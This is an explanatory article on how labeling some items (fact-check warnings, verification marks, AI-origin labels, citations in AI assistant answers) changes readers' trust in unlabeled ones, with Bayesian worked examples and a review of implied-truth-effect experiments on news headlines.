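# How labeling some AI outputs as verified changes trust in unlabeled ones

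## Labels that cover only part of what a reader sees

Partial labeling means labeling some items or claims while leaving similar ones unlabeled. Social media platforms do it when they attach "AI-generated" to some of the pictures in a feed, fact-checkers when they mark some headlines as disputed, and AI assistants when they add links to some sentences of an answer. Partial labeling may affect how much readers believe the labeled items, and it may also lead them to trust the unlabeled ones more or less than they would if nothing had a label.

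Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump, and the answer contains ten factual claims. Six of them, including the price range and the size of the subsidy, are each followed by a link to a web page. The other four, including the pump's expected lifetime, have no link, and the reader isn't told why. The assistant may have searched for a source on pump lifetimes and found none, or it may have written the sentence from its training without searching. The link after the next sentence may cover both sentences. The lifetime may also be wrong. How the reader should interpret the four unlinked claims depends partly on what the six links mean, and the meaning of such labels varies a good deal.

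### Three kinds of label

A warning label marks an item as false, disputed, doubtful or misleading, and these words mean different things. "Disputed", for example, means that somebody objects to the item, which can still be true.

A verification mark, such as "true" or "fact-checked", means only that an item passed a particular check. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), which tests AI-written memos about companies, counts one claim about operating income of $4.5 billion as verified because the figure matches the company's annual filing. The match doesn't show whether the memo's investment case is any good.

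An origin label ("AI-generated", "captured with a camera") tells readers how content was made, but not whether its message is true. A charity can illustrate an accurate report with a generated picture, and a real photograph of one flood can accompany a false story about another. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people believed misleading claims with unlabeled human-made images more when AI images carried labels. One explanation it offers is that readers may confuse origin with truth.

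A citation in an AI answer looks like a verification mark but establishes less. At most, it shows that a source exists. The source may not support the sentence that cites it, and even if it does, the source itself may be wrong.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?*. One of them had followed links to websites that did not exist. The same person said of a link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

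A cited source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for, and the exact rate at which this happens is unknown. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers over 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that draws on Reddit comments. One checker found no support for 28.8% of the claims in the evidence behind the answers, and the other found none for 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims were judged unsupported by both. On its help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

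### Why coverage is partial

Coverage is the share of items that somebody checked and that could therefore have received a label. It is seldom close to 100%, partly because checking is expensive. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write misleading articles and an AI agent fact-check them with web search. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. An ordinary answer about heat pumps should be easier to check than an article designed to mislead, but checking it probably still costs more than writing it, by a smaller factor.

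Checking a text claim by claim multiplies the number of expensive calls when a large model has to read the source for each claim, as *PremiseCheck* (2026) points out. On long documents with long claims, the small purpose-built checkers in *InFi-Check* (2026) took about 34 to 38 seconds per check, and leading commercial models took around 50. At those speeds, ten checks run one after another would take between five and a half and eight and a half minutes. A company can run checks in parallel, and real claims are often shorter, but it still has a reason to check only some of them.

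Other claims have no source that anyone can find. One of the investment memos gave an average customer purchase of $89.11, but the source documents contained no directly matching figure. How common this is depends on which statements one counts. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), AI models judged whether a person or a machine had written a peer review and explained why, and another model used Google Search to check outside facts in the explanations. It left only 124 of 5,477 claims unresolved, or about 2%. But these claims had already been filtered, since the explanations contained 107,645 separate observations and the model extracted only 8,448 candidate claims about the outside world from them. Most of the other observations described the review itself or speculated about its author, and a web search can do little to check those.

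Failing to find evidence for a claim is also different from refuting it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, sorts claims into supported, refuted and insufficient. Its checker may not call a claim refuted merely because the evidence does not mention it, since that would inflate the count of false claims. If an interface shows links for supported claims and nothing for the others, readers can't tell which of the unlinked claims were refuted and which had insufficient evidence.

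Detectors also miss cases they ought to catch. The best recent figures are for origin labels. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms in September 2026. After 24 hours, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals of their AI origin, so missing signals can't explain most of the failures. The researchers also looked at other people's posts on topics such as war and elections. Among those they identified as deepfakes (realistic fabricated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic), only 33% had a label from the platform.

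Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the platforms commonly strip the origin signals from files after upload. A copy that someone downloads and posts elsewhere is therefore harder to detect. The rules also leave gaps. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who publishes deepfakes to disclose them, except people acting in a purely personal capacity. Instagram's disclosure rule for creators does not cover images. On Instagram and YouTube, some labels appear only in a post's description, one or two clicks away, so someone scrolling past won't see them.

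### What AI products label today

The main AI assistants label their answers with citations, but their makers promise different things. OpenAI says ChatGPT answers that draw on web search "may include citations". Anthropic says in *Enabling and using web search* that every Claude response that uses web search includes them. This promise applies to the response as a whole, so a response with one link and nine uncited claims would still meet it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft places citations next to the information they belong to and lists all the sources at the bottom. Microsoft announced more prominent citations for the consumer version of Copilot in *Bringing the best of AI search to Copilot* (2025).

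Google is the most explicit about partial coverage. Links in its Gemini assistant may relate to "parts of" a response, and some responses have none, as Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* explains. If the Sources button is absent, Gemini provided no links for that response. What an uncited sentence means inside a response that does have links, the page leaves open. (An older version of Google's help described a button that colored sentences according to what a search had turned up; the current one does not mention it.)

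Google also attaches general cautions to its AI outputs. Its *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* states that AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, "can and will make mistakes", and *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* gives a similar notice for Gemini. A caution that covers every sentence is not partial labeling, because it gives readers no reason to treat one sentence differently from another.

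The number of links in an answer doesn't show how much of the answer has support. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked nine assistants the same 30 questions in July 2025 and repeated each one five times. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per response and DeepSeek averaged 2.1. The Claude model of the time gave exactly ten on every run, and Ouyang and Narechania suspect this was a fixed setting. If so, it would have given ten links whether an answer made four claims or twenty.

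### Direct and spillover effects

The direct effect of a label is the change it causes in belief about the item that carries it. The spillover effect is belief in an unlabeled item when other items carry labels, minus belief in the same item when nothing is labeled. A positive spillover from warnings is called the implied truth effect, because people believe the items without warnings more, as if someone had checked them and found them true.

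Suppose one group of people sees a display in which only some items are labeled, and a second group sees the same items with no labels. Let L and U be the first group's average belief in the labeled and unlabeled items, and let N be the second group's average belief in the items. The direct effect is L − N and the spillover effect is U − N. An experiment without the second group can still calculate L − U, which equals the direct effect minus the spillover effect. Adding participants to the first group would make that difference more precise but would not separate the two effects.

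To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose an experimenter puts warnings on a random half of a set of headlines, and readers rate the labeled half at 40 out of 100 for accuracy and the unlabeled half at 50. Every row below is consistent with that result.

| Belief when nothing is labeled (N) | Direct effect (40 − N) | Spillover effect (50 − N) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | 0 |
| 44 | −4 | +6 |
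| 54 | −14 | −4 |
| 35 | +5 | +15 |

In the last row, the warnings raise belief in the headlines they mark but raise it even more in the others, so a comparison within the group makes the warnings seem to work. Statisticians know this problem from policy evaluation. As *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) recounts, Sobel showed in 2006 that ignoring spillovers can make a program look beneficial when it harms both the people it treats and the people around them.

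*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) uses a cash-transfer experiment in Kenya as a real example. Haushofer and Shapiro gave about $400 to half the households in randomly chosen villages. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month and their neighbors who had received nothing were consuming $188, a gap of $47. Households in villages outside the program were consuming $217. Compared with those villages, recipients had gained $18 and their neighbors were $29 short. Without that comparison, the whole $47 would have looked like the benefit of the cash.

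In a study of labels, the equivalent of the untouched village is a group of readers who see the same items with every label removed. The items have to be the same, or at least the labels have to be assigned at random, because fact-checkers put warnings on headlines they believe to be false, and readers would rate many of those lower even without a warning. With the heat pump answer, one group would read it with its six links and another would read the same text with none. The study would then compare how strongly each group believes the four claims that have no link in either version.

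A single control group measures the effect at only one level of coverage. Aronow and colleagues caution that the Kenyan figures hold for villages where half the households got money, and might not apply to other shares. To see how the effect changes, economists vary the share at random across groups and compare the untreated units. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops statistical tests for this design. A study of AI answers could likewise vary whether two, five or eight of ten claims have links, and compare trust in the unlinked claims. Readers may well judge an unlinked claim differently when eight others have links than when only two do.

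### Belief, sharing, trust and reliance

Studies of labels also differ in what they measure, and a spillover that appears in one measure may not appear in another. They usually measure belief by asking people how accurate a claim seems. Willingness to share is different, since people don't always share what they believe and sometimes share what they doubt. A label can change one judgment without changing related ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label on a text about a policy lowered the text's perceived accuracy and readers' interest in the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on their support for it.

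When people say how much they trust an AI, they are usually judging the whole system. In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot response. They asked how accurate it was and, separately, how much the participant would trust the chatbot's responses. Confidence ratings and source labels had small effects on first impressions, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the response was correct. Any rating or label applied to the whole response, so the experiment did not measure trust in uncited sentences within it.

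Reliance is what people do with an output, such as adopting an answer or acting on it, and overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. Self-reports are a poor guide to either. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verify chatbot responses at least some of the time. But when Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine assistants and recorded their cursors, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. Average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most of the systems. The sample was small, and a cursor log misses anyone who checks by searching elsewhere, which the survey found to be a common method. Even so, a high trust score is not evidence that anyone checked.

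Discernment, the gap between a person's belief in true items and their belief in false ones, can stay the same when belief changes. For example, if warnings elsewhere in a feed raise belief in every unlabeled headline, true or false, by five points, discernment among those headlines is unchanged, but readers believe the false ones more than before.

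## What a missing label tells a careful reader

Whether a missing label should raise or lower trust in a claim depends on which verdicts readers see. Nobody may have checked the claim. But a checker may also have approved it, if readers see only the bad verdicts, or rejected it, if they see only the good ones. Readers can weigh these possibilities using probability theory, and for a small example counting is enough.

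### Ten claims and a perfect checker

Suppose eight of the ten claims in the heat pump answer are true and two are false. A checker who never makes mistakes examines five of the ten, four true and one false. The reader knows these totals but not which claims are which, so before seeing any labels, the reader should give each claim an 8 in 10 chance of being true.

If the company shows only warnings, the one false claim that the checker caught gets a warning and the other nine claims stay unlabeled. Eight of those nine are true, so the chance that an unlabeled claim is true rises to 89%.

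If the company shows only verification marks, the four true claims that the checker examined get marks and the other six claims don't. Those six are four true claims and one false claim that nobody checked, plus the false claim that the checker caught but the company doesn't flag. Four of the six are true, so the chance that an unmarked claim is true falls to 67%.

If the company shows both the passes and the failures from the same checks, five claims get labels. Four of the five unlabeled claims are true, so the chance that an unlabeled claim is true is still 80%.

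Belief gained in some claims equals belief lost in others, because the total stays at eight, the number of true claims. Under warnings only, the total comes from nine claims at 8/9 and one at zero. Under marks only, it comes from four claims at 1 and six at 4/6. A reader who keeps to this known total can't lower belief in the claims with warnings without raising it in the others, so a negative direct effect produces a positive spillover effect.

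### The same inference with Bayes' rule

Real checkers make mistakes, and readers rarely know exact totals. Bayes' rule replaces the counts with probabilities. For a hypothesis H and an observation O,

P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a card player who glimpses that a card is red. The prior probability that it is the ace of hearts is 1/52. The ace of hearts is certain to be red, and half of all cards are red, so the new probability is (1 × 1/52) divided by 1/2, or 1/26.

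For labels, the hypothesis is that a claim is true and the observation is that it has no label. The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the prior probability that the claim is true
- c, the coverage
- a, the chance that the checker calls a true claim false after examining it
- b, the chance that the checker calls a false claim true after examining it

Take warnings only. A true claim gets a warning if the checker examines it and wrongly rejects it, which has probability ca, so it stays bare with probability 1 − ca. A false claim gets a warning if the checker examines it and rightly rejects it, so it stays bare with probability 1 − c(1 − b). Bayes' rule then gives

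P(true | no label) = p(1 − ca) / [p(1 − ca) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − b))]

With verification marks only, a true claim stays bare unless the checker examines and approves it, and a false claim stays bare unless the checker examines it and approves it by mistake:

P(true | no label) = p(1 − c(1 − a)) / [p(1 − c(1 − a)) + (1 − p)(1 − cb)]

The first result is higher than p if true claims go unlabeled more often than false ones, meaning 1 − ca > 1 − c(1 − b), which simplifies to a + b < 1. The second result is lower than p if 1 − c(1 − a) < 1 − cb, which simplifies to the same condition. Both also require that the checker examines some claims and that the reader isn't already certain. When the company shows both labels, every claim the checker examines gets one. True and false claims then go unlabeled with the same probability, 1 − c, so a missing label leaves the reader's estimate at p.

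The condition a + b < 1 means that the checker approves true claims more often than false ones. A checker who tosses a coin has a + b = 1, and so does one who approves everything. A missing label from either is no evidence about whether a claim is true. When a + b is above 1, the checker approves false claims more often than true ones, so a label is evidence that a claim is false and a missing label is evidence that it is true.

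In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) used a Bayesian model of this kind to predict that putting warnings on some headlines would raise belief in headlines without warnings, and that adding verification marks would remove this increase. They say the first prediction holds whatever the reader believes about checking and errors, but it does require the reader to think the checker does better than chance. They then tested both predictions in experiments on news headlines.

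Suppose the checker for the heat pump answer still examines half the claims, but wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones it examines and wrongly approves 10% of the false ones. With warnings only, an average of 7.8 true claims and 1.1 false ones stay unlabeled. With verification marks only, the averages are 4.2 and 1.9.

| What the company shows | Chance that a bare claim is true, perfect checker | With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10 |
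|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Verification marks only | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The mistakes move the first two results slightly back toward 0.80, and larger mistakes would move them further. If false claims got links almost as often as true ones, a missing link would be very weak evidence against a claim.

All these formulas hold p fixed, but readers may revise p when they see labels. For example, they may take six working links as a sign that the assistant is generally careful, which could offset the fall in trust under marks only.

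### Why coverage matters so much

With the same prior of 0.80 and a perfect checker, a missing label is weak evidence of an error when few outputs are checked, but very strong evidence when most are.

| Coverage | Warnings only | Verification marks only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives an everyday example of an inference with the same form as the one from a missing warning. Someone asks the organizer of a staff picnic whether a colleague named Smith is coming and learns that Smith hasn't said no. This means nothing if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, confidence that Smith is coming should grow with the number of replies.

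Drawing a conclusion from a missing label is like reading a train timetable, an example Hahn and colleagues take from the philosopher Douglas Walton. If the timetable for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle doesn't list Hatfield, a passenger can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. If the timetable listed only half the stops, the conclusion would be much weaker.

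People do seem to infer that a claim is true when a source doesn't deny it, and false when a source doesn't confirm it, though with varying confidence. Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to rate short arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from the lack of a denial ("the source doesn't say it is false, so it is true") averaged 3.36. That is well above zero, but this is a low bar because no rating could fall below zero. In the library case they averaged 6.16, against 4.0 for arguments from the lack of a confirmation. The order was reversed for the train timetable and the hospital notes, and there was no significant difference for the newspapers. Readers of labels may therefore find a missing warning more or less convincing than a missing mark for reasons that have little to do with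 the formulas.

Coverage also affects how noticeable a missing label is. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses Bayes' rule to predict that less probable absences should be more noticeable. A single claim without a link among nine that have links should therefore stand out more than one in an answer where most claims have no link.

Both formulas return p when coverage is zero. Stephens illustrates this with bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Finding no tracks is evidence that no bear has visited, but only if somebody looked. It is also no longer evidence if a friend covers up any tracks. Platforms do the same when they strip origin signals from uploaded files, because a generated image may then lack a label just as a photograph does.

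### When true claims are easier to check

So far we have assumed that the checker is equally likely to check a true claim and a false one, which is doubtful for AI answers. A search will find the size of a heat pump subsidy on a government web page. But if the assistant made up the pump's lifetime, there may be no page that mentions the figure, and a search will neither support nor refute it. The claim then counts as unchecked in the formulas.

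Let t be the coverage among true claims and f the coverage among false ones. With both labels in use, the result is now

P(true | no label) = p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This is lower than p whenever t is greater than f. In the ten-claim answer, suppose the perfect checker reaches a verdict on six of the eight true claims and one of the two false ones. Two of the three unlabeled claims are then true, so the chance that an unlabeled claim is true is 67% instead of 80%. A missing label is now evidence against a claim even though the company shows every verdict it has. If the company showed only marks, two of the four unlabeled claims would be true, so the chance would be 50%. If it showed only warnings, the chance would stay at 8 in 9, because a perfect checker never puts a warning on a true claim, however many it examines.

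A missing label can also count slightly in a claim's favor, because fact-checkers often choose stories that already look suspicious. If the checker examined only two of the eight true claims and one of the two false ones, seven claims would have neither label, and six of those would be true. An unlabeled claim would then have an 86% chance of being true, compared with 80% for all ten claims.

When both labels are in use, a missing label is neutral only if t and f are equal. Inferences from a single kind of label hold under much larger differences. A missing warning still favors a claim as long as ta is less than f(1 − b). With the error rates used earlier, that fails only if coverage is more than 18 times as high among true claims as among false ones. A missing verified mark still counts against a claim as long as t(1 − a) is greater than fb, which fails only if coverage is more than 9.5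 times as high among false claims as among true ones. Differences that large are possible, for instance if a team checks only likely hoaxes, but modest selection does not reverse either inference.

### Warranted and excess trust

The warranted value is the probability that an unlabeled claim is true, given the actual labeling policy, coverage and error rates. Excess trust is a reader's belief minus that value. If the system shows only warnings, and a perfect checker examines half the claims, the warranted value in the ten-claim answer is 0.89. Suppose a reader's belief in the unlabeled claims is 0.80 when nothing has a label and 0.95 when some claims have warnings. The spillover effect is then 0.15, of which 0.09 is warranted (0.89 − 0.80) and 0.06 is excess (0.95 − 0.89).

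A positive spillover is therefore not an error in itself. David Rand, who co-wrote *The Implied Truth Effect*, told MIT News that the effect is "actually perfectly rational", because an untagged story may be one that somebody verified. He is right that trust should rise, but whether readers overreact depends on how much it rises and where it started. A reader who starts by giving each claim only a 60% chance of being true and applies Bayes' rule correctly reaches 75%, well short of 89%.

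To separate the two parts, researchers need to know the share of unlabeled items that are true as well as the size of the spillover. In the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, each participant saw 32 headlines, half of them true. In the warnings group, 12 of the 16 false headlines had a "FALSE" stamp, which left 20 unstamped headlines, 16 of them true. A reader who knew this should have raised their belief that an unstamped headline was true from 50% to 80%.

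Even a fully warranted rise in credibility misleads readers about particular claims. In the ten-claim answer, the false claim that the checker missed rises in credibility from 0.80 to 0.89. Readers are still better informed overall. If error is the squared distance between belief and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), the total over the ten claims falls from 1.6 to about 0.89. But the error on the missed claim rises from 0.64 to 0.79. If that claim is the one about the pump's lifetime and the reader's decision depends on it, the lower total does little to help. Marks on verified claims have the opposite effect, lowering belief in true claims that nobody checked.

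Trust also affects how carefully people check what they read. Danenberg and Fudenberg (2024), in *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)*, model social media users who want to share true stories but must make an effort to spot false ones. For a given mix of stories, the amount of attention worth giving is proportional to the chance that a false story escapes the platform's flags. As an invented example, suppose that without flags, users spot 80 of every 100 false stories they see and share the other 20. If the platform then flags 30 of the 100, users cut their attention by 30% and spot only 56% of the remaining 70, so they share about 31. In this example, the platform has to flag more than 75 of the 100 before users share fewer false stories than they did without flags.

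These users judge probabilities correctly and put in less effort because it has become less useful to them. In the full model, where shared stories change what later users see, Danenberg and Fudenberg find that flagging a small share of false stories leaves more false stories on the platform than flagging none, for some parameter values but not others. They contrast this result with a model by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius in which a regulator always prefers some censorship to none.

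### What readers need to know

Working out the warranted value requires knowing a good deal about the labeling system. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, build on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's five conditions for knowing something from silence. A source must exist, it must cover the subject reliably, enough time must have passed for it to report, it must have stayed silent, and the person must be in a position to receive a report. Labels can fail several of these conditions. An "AI-generated" notice hidden behind a click or two fails the last one. Labels can also arrive late. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email, according to which Facebook took more than three days to attach its "disputed" tag after fact-checkers had disputed an article. With a delay that long, effective coverage of a story posted this morning may be close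 to zero.

The most serious mistake is often misunderstanding the labeling policy. Links in an AI answer work roughly like verification marks, since the assistant adds them where it has found something. A reader who is used to warnings may assume that the assistant would have flagged any problem. In the ten-claim answer with marks only, this reader gives an unmarked claim an 89% chance of being true, 22 points above the warranted 67%. A reader who mistakes a warnings-only policy for a marks-only one underestimates by the same amount. Google's help page for Gemini doesn't make clear which policy applies to links, so even readers who look it up have to guess.

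Explaining a labeling policy doesn't fully prevent people from misreading a missing label. Pennycook and colleagues told one group that true headlines would get a "TRUE" stamp, false ones a "FALSE" stamp and unchecked ones no stamp. Afterwards, 16% of that group still said that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headlines without a stamp. *When do Misinformation Policies (not) Work?* (2022) similarly presents a theoretical model in which the success of policies such as censorship depends on how well people reason strategically.

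Wrong guesses about coverage can be as serious. Under warnings only, a reader who assumes 90% coverage when the true figure is 10% has an excess of 16 points. Under marks only, the reverse mistake produces an excess of 50 points. Coverage also varies between platforms that use similar labels. In an upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, Instagram labeled 14 of 17 AI-made images and X labeled 7 of 17. If those rates hold beyond that small sample, half of all images are AI-made, and neither platform labels real photographs by mistake, an unlabeled image has an 85% chance of being real on Instagram and a 63% chance on X.

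The checker's errors matter less when coverage is low. If it wrongly approves half of the false claims it examines, the warranted value under warnings drops from 0.98 to 0.88 at 90% coverage, but only from 0.89 to 0.84 at 50% coverage.

Readers also need to know what the check was for. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacies in web texts. One participant in its user study worried that people would assume the text without highlights was fine. A sentence can be free of fallacies and still contain a wrong number. The tool doesn't check facts, so the lack of a highlight doesn't make a sentence more likely to be accurate, unless fallacies and factual errors tend to occur together.

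## Experiments with warnings on some news headlines

In two online experiments with Americans, Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people rate the other headlines as slightly more accurate and made people more willing to share those headlines. In both experiments, this spillover effect was about a third as large as the warnings' effect on the headlines that carried them. Two other teams looked for the same spillover and found no clear sign of it, but their experiments could easily have missed an effect that small.

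### "Disputed" tags and belief

In the summer of 2017, 5,271 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked, and half were true stories from mainstream outlets. A control group saw no tags. For everyone else, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag Facebook used at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The six tagged headlines varied between participants, so every false headline appeared both with and without the tag.

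Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate", which Pennycook and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The tags lowered ratings of tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised ratings of untagged ones by 0.011. These changes are equivalent to one in ten ratings of tagged headlines dropping by one step and one in thirty ratings of untagged headlines rising by one step. Among untagged headlines, ratings rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones, so participants' ability to tell them apart hardly changed.

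The rise is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). The researchers departed from their preregistered analysis after learning that it could produce biased results, but they report that the original analysis leads to the same conclusions. The estimate may be slightly low because it includes headlines that participants rated before seeing any tag. Since the headlines were in random order, that would be two or three per person.

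Readers who knew how the tags worked would have had reason to react much more strongly. Of the 18 untagged headlines, 12 were true, so an untagged headline had a 67% chance of being true, compared with 50% for all 24. Nobody told the participants this, and an accuracy rating isn't a probability. Still, a rise of about one point in a hundred gives little reason to think people overreacted on average. They also reacted weakly to the tags themselves, perhaps because many didn't notice or understand them. Of the participants asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headline.

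### "FALSE" stamps and sharing

For their second experiment, in February 2019, Pennycook and colleagues replaced the small tag with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. They also explained the labeling policy in advance and told participants that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. The 1,568 participants all used social media and were willing to share political content there. They saw 16 false and 16 true headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one on Facebook.

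One group saw no stamps. A second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. The last two rows of the table average the stamped and unstamped headlines in each group.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
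| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, willingness to share rose by 6.4 percentage points for false headlines without a stamp and by 3.6 points for true ones. This narrowed the gap between them from 11.1 points to 8.3. People in this group were still less willing to share false headlines overall, because three quarters of those headlines had a stamp, which cut sharing almost in half.

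Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the spillover, as the researchers had predicted. In fact it went further than they predicted, and people were less willing to share unstamped headlines than the control group was. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing depends on more than belief. A story without a stamp may look like a risky thing to pass on when others carry a "TRUE". Whatever the reason, the true headlines that nobody had checked lost more than the unchecked false ones did, 5.7 points against 2.9. (The paper also gives the control figure for true headlines as 40.1% in one place, which would make the loss 4.9 points.)

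Participants' own explanations fit the researchers' account. Among those who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both stamps. Only the 16.0% were plainly mistaken, because their instructions had ruled this out. The instructions for the group with only "FALSE" stamps implied that Snopes had checked 24 of the 32 headlines and found 12 of them false. The other 12 had passed and made up most of the 20 unstamped headlines, so any one unstamped headline was more likely to be verified than unchecked. The most accurate answer was that an unstamped headline could be either, and 6.3% wrote something like this.

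### Comparing the rise with the warranted one

In the group with "FALSE" stamps only, the stamps justified raising belief in an unstamped headline by 30 points, from 50% to 80%. The much smaller rises in sharing, of 6.4 and 3.6 points, don't show that people underreacted, because sharing a headline isn't the same as believing it.

The "TRUE" stamps provide a rough standard for judging the effect of a missing "FALSE" stamp. A "TRUE" stamp raised sharing of a headline by only 5.1 points, and a missing "FALSE" stamp raised sharing of true headlines by 3.6 points, or about 70% as much. If a reader trusts Snopes completely and initially gives a headline a 50% chance of being true, a "TRUE" stamp should raise belief by 50 points and a missing "FALSE" stamp by 30, or 60% as much. If the reader starts at 70%, the share is 68%. These figures are close to the observed 70%, which suggests that readers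 reacted about as strongly as they should have. But the calculation assumes that sharing rises in proportion to belief, which nobody tested, and the two increases are too imprecise to tell apart statistically.

Careful readers could also show a larger rise for false headlines, so the rise does not show that people were gullible. When three quarters of headlines have been checked, a careful reader who gives a headline a one-in-three chance of being true should go up to 67% on seeing no warning. A reader who is already 90% sure should only go up to 97%. A missing warning should therefore raise belief more for doubtful headlines, and false headlines are more often doubtful.

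### How many false headlines need a warning

At low coverage the gains of the many untagged false headlines could outweigh the losses of the few tagged ones. Suppose warnings lower belief in each tagged false headline by W and raise belief in each untagged one by I. If a share s of the false headlines gets tags, average belief in false headlines changes by

(1 − s) × I − s × W

This is negative, meaning the warnings help, when s is greater than I / (W + I). In the first experiment, the break-even share is 0.011 / (0.032 + 0.011), or about 26%. In the second, which measured sharing, it is 6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%. Pennycook and colleagues put the break-even share at about one third.

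These figures are imprecise. Taking opposite ends of the two confidence intervals in the first experiment gives break-even shares of 8% and 58%.

The calculation also leaves out true headlines. Warnings on false headlines made people believe the true ones more, and a full accounting would weigh that benefit against any harm. The calculation treats every headline as equally widely read and equally harmful, although a platform may do more good by tagging the ten most popular hoaxes than a hundred obscure ones. On the other hand, fact-checkers usually reserve warnings for outright fabrications. Pennycook and colleagues point out that heavily slanted stories and conspiracy theories built from real events may therefore go untagged and gain credibility from the warnings on other stories.

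Treating W and I as fixed is the most serious omission. The researchers measured them when half or three quarters of the false headlines had warnings, and the spillover should be smaller when readers know that few headlines get checked. For a reader who knows the coverage c and trusts a perfect checker, Bayes' rule gives a break-even share of c(1 − p), where p is the reader's prior belief that a headline is true. This is always less than c, so for this reader warnings lower average belief in false headlines at any coverage. Belief in true headlines rises by the same total amount.

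Low coverage does harm when readers overestimate it. Suppose a reader initially gives each headline a 50% chance of being true and assumes that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines. The warnings then break even if fact-checkers catch 25% of the false headlines. If they catch only 7%, the reader's average belief in false headlines rises from 50% to 62%. Readers who don't take the warnings seriously could also end up worse off if they still find a missing warning reassuring.

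### Two experiments without a clear spillover

Clayton, Blair and colleagues, in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, ran a similar experiment in May 2017 with 2,994 people, also from Mechanical Turk. One group saw no headlines, and the rest rated three true and six false headlines about American politics. In some groups, four of the false ones carried a tag reading either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by Snopes and PolitiFact, another fact-checking organization.

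Without tags, 29% of ratings of the false headlines were somewhat or very accurate. The "Disputed" tag reduced this to 19% and "Rated false" to 16%. But belief in the two false headlines left untagged barely changed. On a scale from 1 to 4, it rose by 0.02 when the other false headlines were tagged "Disputed" and by 0.04 when they were tagged "Rated false", and neither change was statistically significant. The same goes for belief in the true headlines, which rose by 0.06 and 0.03.

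The two results are compatible. On the same four-point scale, the spillover in Pennycook's first experiment was about 0.03, between Clayton and colleagues' two estimates. Clayton and colleagues say they lacked the precision to detect an effect of that size. Their confidence interval for the "Disputed" tags runs from −0.07 to 0.11, more than four times as wide as Pennycook's. The interval is this wide partly because each participant saw at most two untagged false headlines and three true ones, compared with 18 untagged headlines in Pennycook's experiment, which was also larger.

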